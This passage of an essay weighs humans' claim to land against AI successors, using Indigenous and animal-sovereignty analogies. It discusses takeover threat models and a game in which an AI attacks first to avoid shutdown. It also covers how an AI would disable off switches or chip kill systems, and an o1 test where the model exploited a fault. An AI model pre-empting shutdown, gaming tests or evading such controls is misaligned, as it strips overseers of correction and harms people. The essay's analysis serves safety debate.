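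The wild animal sovereignty model offers no independent argument against a successor AI that weighs everything correctly, because it presupposes that the better-use argument is false. Anyone who accepts a right to place already denies that a larger gain is enough to justify taking the land. A maximizer who rejects that right would learn from the model only that other people disagree.

Supporters of the human claim might answer that the maximizer has the unusual view, since few people would kill one person and use the organs to save five. But land is not a body part, and people accept some forced transfers of it. A government may take a house to build a railway if it pays the owner. A defender of better use could say that AI successors would be doing the same thing on a larger scale and paying more.

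The comparison with compulsory purchase fails for sovereign peoples. A government that takes a house acts under laws that also bind and protect the owner, who can go to court and vote against it. France may not take a street in Brussels for a French railway, however useful the line or generous the payment. People accept forced transfers for a better use within a political community but not between communities. If humans and AI successors are separate peoples, the ordinary rule would bar the AIs from taking human land for a better use. If they share a society, humans could face compulsory purchase like any other citizens.

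This shows that the model fits what most people already believe about nations, but not that those beliefs are true. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong show that consistent weighing can lead to extreme conclusions. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, and if each had a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain, together they would outweigh humanity about a thousand times over. Ensuring their well-being might then be the highest ethical priority. Some readers will conclude that humans should reorder their lives around insects, and others that something must be wrong with the principle.

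Humans who defend their territory against AI successors have to reason in the second way. They can start from a case they are sure about, such as the people of Bikini, whose claim did not depend on the US Navy having a poor use for the atoll. If that is right, a larger benefit to outsiders does not by itself defeat a people's claim to its home, and the benefit to super-beneficiaries differs only in being much larger. A maximizer could reply that a large enough benefit would have justified moving the islanders, and the model contains no further argument against this. To persuade such a successor, humans would have to argue in its own terms, by pointing to how little of the world they hold and how uncertain its estimates of welfare are.

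## Finding who will enforce the claim

An AI successor could accept every step of the argument so far and still change its mind later, when humans had no way to hold it to its word. Wild animals are already in this position. In 1980 the US Congress barred oil production in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge in Alaska, where the Porcupine caribou herd goes to calve. In 2017 it voted to sell oil leases there. The caribou still needed their calving grounds but had no say in the decision.

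### Sovereignty on the stronger side's terms

Some critics think that calling animals sovereign hides this dependence. Dinesh Wadiwel, a political theorist whom Papadopoulos quotes, asks why supporters of wild animal sovereignty leave the key decisions to humans. A sovereign has to make agreements, acquire and maintain property, and provide security, and humans would do all of this on the animals' behalf.

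Taiaiake Alfred, a Mohawk political theorist, rejects sovereignty as a goal for Indigenous peoples, who "can never match the awesome coercive force of the state". Alfred argues that pursuing sovereignty keeps them dependent on the state and forces them to keep reacting to it. Papadopoulos gives the example of Canada, which recognizes many Indigenous communities as sovereign, with some caveats, while many of their members live in insecurity or crisis.

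The anthropologist Paul Nadasdy describes another drawback in the Yukon, where First Nations began signing land claim and self-government agreements with Canada in the 1990s. The agreements gave them real powers, but to use those powers they had to organize like small states, with citizen lists and borders across land that neighbors had shared. Humans who wanted an AI successor's recognition might face similar pressure, for instance to replace slow parliaments with a single office that could answer at the successor's speed.

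Donaldson and Kymlicka's 2025 book describes models of diplomacy between species that could lead to international treaties. Bauböck, who doubts that animals can share in the equality of states, replies that these would still be treaties among states, with international institutions checking that states complied. The United States and Canada signed such an agreement on the Porcupine caribou in 1987, but it did not prevent Congress from voting in 2017 to open the herd's calving grounds to oil and gas leasing.

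Humans can negotiate a treaty and complain when the other side breaks it, so they could help write the law that would bind them and their successors. But Bauböck says that the current US administration is openly challenging the legal equality of states. If a powerful government can do that to other humans, a successor could too.

### Protectorates

Hooley recognizes this dependence by proposing that wild animals live in protectorates, a new political category modeled on protected states, which keep some self-government under a stronger power's protection. Hooley mainly objects that the sovereignty model obscures what human states must do to stop their own citizens from harming wild animals. For example, a promise not to invade a forest does nothing about poachers, who are criminals their own government ought to catch.

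The threat to human land might come from one AI system among many. Systems that had promised to respect that land would also have to police each other, and humans might be unable to do it for them.

Human protectorates have a mixed record. Japan forced a protectorate on Korea in 1905 and took control of its foreign affairs. Two years later the Korean emperor secretly sent envoys to a peace conference in The Hague, but the conference refused to admit them. Japan annexed Korea in 1910.

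In 1895 the British government planned to hand its protectorate of Bechuanaland, now Botswana, to Cecil Rhodes's company, which wanted to open it to settlers. Three rulers, Khama, Sebele and Bathoen, sailed to Britain and spoke in churches and town halls across the country. They won enough public support that the government kept them under its own protection, in exchange for a strip of land for a railway. They were also lucky, because a failed raid by Rhodes's men into the Transvaal a few weeks later discredited Rhodes. Botswana became independent in 1966.

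The Korean envoys found nobody powerful to take their side, while the three rulers found supporters among the protecting power's own voters. Bechuanaland was also mostly desert, and geologists did not find its large diamond deposits until 1967.

### Getting the stronger side to accept the cost

Cochrane considers enforcement from the side of the stronger party, humans. A new political community of humans and animals would ask its human members to give up meat and some control over land. It can be peaceful and orderly only if most of them "somehow accept" its authority, a phrase Cochrane takes from Bernard Williams. Cochrane thinks this acceptance requires solidarity, meaning that people see animals as fellow members and are willing to make sacrifices for them.

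Cochrane considers two reasons to doubt that such solidarity is possible. Women, the propertyless and colonized peoples won membership largely by fighting for it, but animals cannot demand it. Solidarity may also require give and take, and animals cannot knowingly make sacrifices for humans. Cochrane answers that children and seriously disabled people also rely on others to speak for them, yet most people accept them as full members. People also feel solidarity with strangers of the same class or religion who will never repay them.

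On this view, people can build solidarity. Governments created national feeling through myths, symbols, common languages and festivals, and laws both reflect and shape attitudes.

These answers show that the strong can come to care about the weak, but not that they usually do. Few people today accept the sacrifices Cochrane asks for. Factory farming is legal and common, and most consumers will pay little to reduce the suffering it causes. If AI successors were as reluctant to make sacrifices for humans as most people are to make them for pigs, an agreement between leaders would not protect human land for long.

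### The Two Row Wampum

For well over a century, European colonists treated the Haudenosaunee as a power in their own right, though historians dispute the 1613 date of the Two Row Wampum, the treaty symbolized by a ship and a canoe. The Dutch and then the English wanted furs from the Haudenosaunee, who also lived between the English colonies and French Canada. Each empire had reason to fear that they would join the other.

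Britain drove France out of Canada in the war that ended in 1763, so the Haudenosaunee could no longer play one empire against the other. During the American Revolution most of them sided with Britain, and in 1779 American troops burned more than 40 of their towns.

In 1794 the Oneida, Onondaga, Cayuga and Seneca got one more good treaty from the United States, which was at war with Native nations in Ohio and feared another war with Britain. At Canandaigua, New York, the United States acknowledged their lands and promised never to claim them. The promise protected them much less once those dangers had passed. New York State bought up Oneida land in deals that federal law forbade, and by 1920 the Oneida held 32 acres there out of a reservation of about 300,000. The Seneca sued over a planned federal dam, but the courts held that Congress could override the treaty. In the 1960s the dam flooded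 about 10,000 acres of Seneca land and forced some 600 people to move.

The United States still sends cloth to the Haudenosaunee every year, as the 1794 treaty requires. The cloth costs almost nothing, but keeping its promise about the land would have meant not building the dam.

### How Native nations lost their land

In a 2021 paper in *Science*, Justin Farrell and colleagues compared the historical lands of Native nations in the contiguous United States with the land they hold now. The nations had lost 98.9 percent of their land. About 42 percent of the tribes in the historical records have no recognized land today, and the others hold on average 2.6 percent of what they once had. Their present lands are hotter and drier than their historical lands and less likely to lie over oil and gas.

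These nations had treaties and sometimes won in court. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia ignored the ruling, President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it, and the federal government removed the Cherokee within a few years. In 1903 the Court decided that Congress could break treaties with Native nations whenever it chose.

Private property did not protect the land either. From 1887, the federal government divided much of the remaining tribal land into individual plots and sold what it called the surplus. Many owners then sold their plots or lost them to unpaid taxes. Native landholdings fell from about 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934. Humans could lose land to AI buyers through a similar series of sales, as discussed earlier, though most Native owners were poor and had little real choice.

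Written promises still had some value. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never ended the Muscogee (Creek) reservation in Oklahoma, which includes much of Tulsa, so it was still Native land under federal criminal law. The treaties gave the Muscogee something to cite once they found judges who would listen. But the judges belonged to the stronger side, and Congress could still override the ruling.

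### North Sentinel Island

North Sentinel, an island about ten kilometers wide in the Andaman Sea, belongs to India. A hunting people live there and drive strangers away with bows and arrows. India has never conquered them. In 1956 it made the island a tribal reserve and forbade anyone to come within five kilometers, according to The Express Tribune. The navy patrols the zone, and intruders risk fines and prison.

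Official estimates put the number of islanders at about 50, according to Arab News' *Encroaching world threatens India's last 'uncontacted' tribe* (2026). The anthropologist Anstice Justin visited them from 1986 to 2004 with government missions that brought gifts of coconuts. Under the present policy of "eyes on, hands off", officials watch from a distance.

Outsiders still try to land. In 2018 the islanders killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary who had evaded the patrols. In March 2025 another American, Mykhailo Polyakov, landed for five minutes, hoping to become a YouTube star. He served 25 days in jail and paid a fine of about $161. Police arrested two fishermen near the island in February 2026. The Andaman police chief admits that the patrols cannot stop every intrusion.

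The greatest danger is disease. Survival International, which campaigns for Indigenous peoples, says that contact reduced the population of the Great Andamanese, who lived on nearby islands, by as much as 99 percent. Its director, Caroline Pearce, said in *Attempted contact with the Sentinelese tribe* (2025) that Polyakov had put the whole tribe at risk. Justin thinks complete isolation can't last and suggests carefully regulated meetings to warn the islanders that others may disturb them. Survival International replies that the islanders have made it clear they do not want contact.

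The Sentinelese can stop a missionary with arrows but not the Indian navy, so the exclusion zone around their island exists because India chooses to keep it. India gives up little by doing so. The island covers about 60 square kilometers of a country of 3.3 million, and it has no harbor or known minerals that India needs. Enough Indians and foreigners also care about the islanders that taking the land would cause a scandal.

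Great Nicobar, farther south, is home to the Shompen, most of whom also avoid outsiders. The island is near one of the world's busiest shipping lanes, and in 2022 the Indian government gave environmental clearance for a container port, an airport and a new town there. Under similar laws, the same government protected an isolated people less when their land was valuable.

### What humans can do that animals cannot

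In an Anishinaabe story that Papadopoulos retells from the writer Leanne Betasamosake Simpson, the deer leave because people have been wasting their meat. The people go looking for them, learn why they left and promise to do better, and the deer return. Leaving worked because the people needed the deer. Real animals can also move away from people who treat them badly, but a developer who wants only the land benefits when they leave.

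Humans have more options than wild animals. They can explain what they want, look for allies, as Khama and the other rulers did in Britain, and ask for lasting legal protection. The people of the Åland Islands, between Sweden and Finland, speak Swedish, and after the First World War they asked to join Sweden. In 1921 the League of Nations left the islands with Finland but required guarantees for their language and land. Outsiders still need the islands' permission to buy land there. Finland has honored the guarantees for more than a century, although the League no longer exists.

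Having their own parliament and Sweden's attention helped the islanders hold Finland to its promise. Finland also lost little by keeping it. Humans might make a similar arrangement with AI systems, letting them own businesses and computing power but requiring local consent before they can own land.

Humans can also still shape AI systems, as Zeng and colleagues point out, and for now they are the stronger side.

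### Trading with AI instead of fighting it

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, ask how humans could use this early advantage to avoid a war. They consider AI systems with their own goals and about as much power as humans. Companies now own such systems and would want to switch off or retrain any that did not share the companies' goals. A system that expected this would have reason to attack first.

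Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a game in which each side either attacks or ignores the other. To attack is to try to permanently disempower the other side. The numbers measure how much each side gets of what it wants.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI does better by attacking either way, and so do humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when holding back would have given them 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and punishing the AI for attacking does not solve it, because the AI already expects humans to switch it off.

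An agreement not to attack would not solve the problem either, because if one side broke the agreement and won, no court would be left to enforce it. A treaty in which AI successors promised to leave all human land alone would have the same flaw.

Salib and Goldstein also consider giving AI systems basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted. Suppose AI systems then get a payoff of 1,500 if they obey humans and 1,000 if they rebel, while humans get 3,500 by making them work and 3,000 by leaving them alone. Neither side gains by changing course, but this depends on the exact numbers. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have too little to divide, because they would need to give the AI more than 1,000 for it to obey and keep more than 3,000 for themselves.

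Every protection that humans grant an AI requires them to give something up, so the AI has reason to doubt that they will keep honoring it. Salib and Goldstein don't discuss human territory, but the same reasoning applies to it. A right that keeps AI successors off human land would deny them the use of that land, so humans would have reason to doubt that the AIs would keep honoring the right.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose rights that benefit both sides. AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations do. An AI might sell a vaccine formula in exchange for computing time. Either side could cheat on a single sale, but a court could make the cheater pay.

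In their example, each honest trade is worth 3 to each side, while a successful attack would bring 5,000. But the two sides can trade repeatedly, and after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 from an attack.

As evidence, Salib and Goldstein cite research on trade and violence. Indian towns where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace.

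### When trade stops paying

Salib and Goldstein don't account for people usually valuing a gain less the longer they have to wait for it, and say that including this would generally just mean more trades. But with a constant discount, more trades may never be enough. If the first trade is worth 3 and each later one is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. An AI that traded once a day would prefer peace if it discounted the future by less than about 20 percent a year, but one that traded once a year would have to discount it by less than 0.06 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, as Salib and Goldstein say of their payoffs, but an impatient AI, or one with little to gain from each trade, could still prefer to attack.

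Trade also keeps the peace only if neither side knows when the trade will end. An AI that expected to stop needing humans on a certain date would have a reason to attack by then.

The main dispute is whether AI will keep needing humans. Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that it can pay to hire someone who is worse than you at a job. They imagine Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost work, so she hires Betty, an accountant, who takes an hour and charges $300. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay humans to maintain its servers, because humans can do the work without using chips.

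The argument fails if AI is short of something that humans also need. Salib and Goldstein say that an AI short of energy would have reason to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". This seriously limits the argument's use for a territorial claim, which covers land, water and sunlight. If AI successors lack these, trade gives them no reason to spare human land.

They also admit that rights for AI would be useless against a system so strong that it would lose nothing by attacking. Rights could even help a weaker system become that strong, since it could use its wealth to buy weapons or improve itself. They would therefore deny AI systems any right to improve or copy themselves freely, or to keep their activities secret. An AI that broke these rules could lose money or its right to trade.

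Granting AI systems rights early might also be hard to undo, because they would soon be part of daily life. Salib and Goldstein answer that people would unite against AI systems that had tried to take over, and that granting rights too early is still better than granting them too late. An early grant would show AI systems that humans meant to cooperate. This matters because, even with trade, there are two stable outcomes, lasting peace and mutual attack, and each side will choose peace only if it expects the other to.

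The Haudenosaunee traded with Europeans for nearly two centuries, and both sides profited. The trade helped keep the peace while Europeans wanted furs more than farmland, but it did not protect Haudenosaunee land once settlers wanted farmland more.

### A small claim and an indifferent AI

If humans have little to sell, they might hope that AI successors will leave them alone because humans ask for only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light.

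Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, rejects this hope in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He compares the Earth's share of the Sun's light to $77 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. Arnault would not miss $77, but he will not send it to you just because you ask. Similarly, a superintelligence gathering all the Sun's light would lose a little of it by leaving a gap for the Earth, and Yudkowsky argues it would have no reason to do so unless it cared about something on Earth.

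Yudkowsky also denies that comparative advantage would protect humans. Trade with Native Americans made Europeans richer, but they could still do better by taking the land, which could be worth more to them than anything its people could sell. Comparative advantage assumes that both sides will go on existing whether or not they trade. In Salib and Goldstein's example, Alice saves $200 by hiring Betty. If Alice could take Betty's house without consequences, the $200 would give her little reason not to.

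Yudkowsky doubts that a superintelligence would be easygoing and take only what it needed, because companies want AI that solves hard problems and will replace any system that gives up easily. He cites a 2024 test of OpenAI's model o1, whose task was to break into software and retrieve a hidden text. The software failed to start because of a fault in the test, but the model found another fault that let it start the software and get the text.

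The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that sparing humans would take so few of an AI's resources that even a trace of kindness would be enough, and that training on human writing and human approval might leave at least a trace. Yudkowsky has replied to arguments of this kind that there are far more possible small uses of resources than anyone's resources could cover, so the kindness would have to be aimed at humans in particular.

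The AI's kindness would also have to extend to humans' right to place. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so all of humanity runs on about 800 billion watts, less than a hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A slightly kind AI could keep everyone alive indoors on that much power and take the rest of the planet. This would satisfy a wish to keep humans alive but not their right to place.

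In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi suggests that humans could promise that, if they ever become able to, they will run simulations of AI takeovers and reward the AI systems that spare people. An AI that could not tell whether it was in such a simulation might then spare humans just in case. This requires the AI to take the promise seriously, and nobody has tested whether one would.

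Risk gives an indifferent AI a more ordinary reason to hold back. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that destroys 20 percent of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect to end up with 40 percent on average, so each would prefer a peace that gives it more. If an AI instead had a 99 percent chance of winning a war that destroyed 1 percent of resources, it could expect about 98 percent, so it would leave humans alone only if they held less than about 2 percent.

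On a crowded Earth, humans want far more than 2 percent, and the threat of war would not protect what they have. If they held only one part in two billion of the solar system, an AI that stood to lose everything would gain from war only if its combined risk of defeat and damage was below about one in two billion. A small claim therefore helps even with an AI that cares nothing for humans, as long as humans can still do it some harm.

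This reply is weak against a superintelligence that has already spread beyond the Earth, because humans could no longer put everything it had at risk. Leaving humans alone could also be dangerous for it, since they might build a rival.

### While humans still have the advantage

Salib and Goldstein suggest ways to deter an AI attack on humans. Humans could build an off switch for dangerous AI systems, and even one that worked only some of the time would make an attack riskier. They could also build a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if humans were about to lose, since humans can live without those chips much more easily than AI can. But a more capable AI would have good reason to find and disable such a system before attacking, and a false alarm could destroy the chip supply.

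Humans might also benefit from rivalry among AI successors, as the Haudenosaunee did from the rivalry between Britain and France. A successor that wanted human allies would have a reason to respect human land. But Salib and Goldstein think it plausible that all copies of the first powerful AI will act as a single agent because they would share the same goals. Even if there were rivals, one might defeat the others, which would end the rivalry.

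The most reliable protection would be AI successors that wanted to respect the human claim. Cochrane has to hope that people will learn to care about animals through education, the arts and new laws, but humans train AI systems and so have some direct influence over what those systems value. Humans could try to train them to respect weaker communities and their places, and check whether that respect lasted as the systems grew more capable.

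Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. Yudkowsky thinks present methods cannot do it at all, and the only answer he sees to the race among companies is an international treaty that stops the development of superintelligence everywhere. Humans could enforce such a treaty among themselves by inspecting one another's data centers and punishing violations while they were still stronger than AI.
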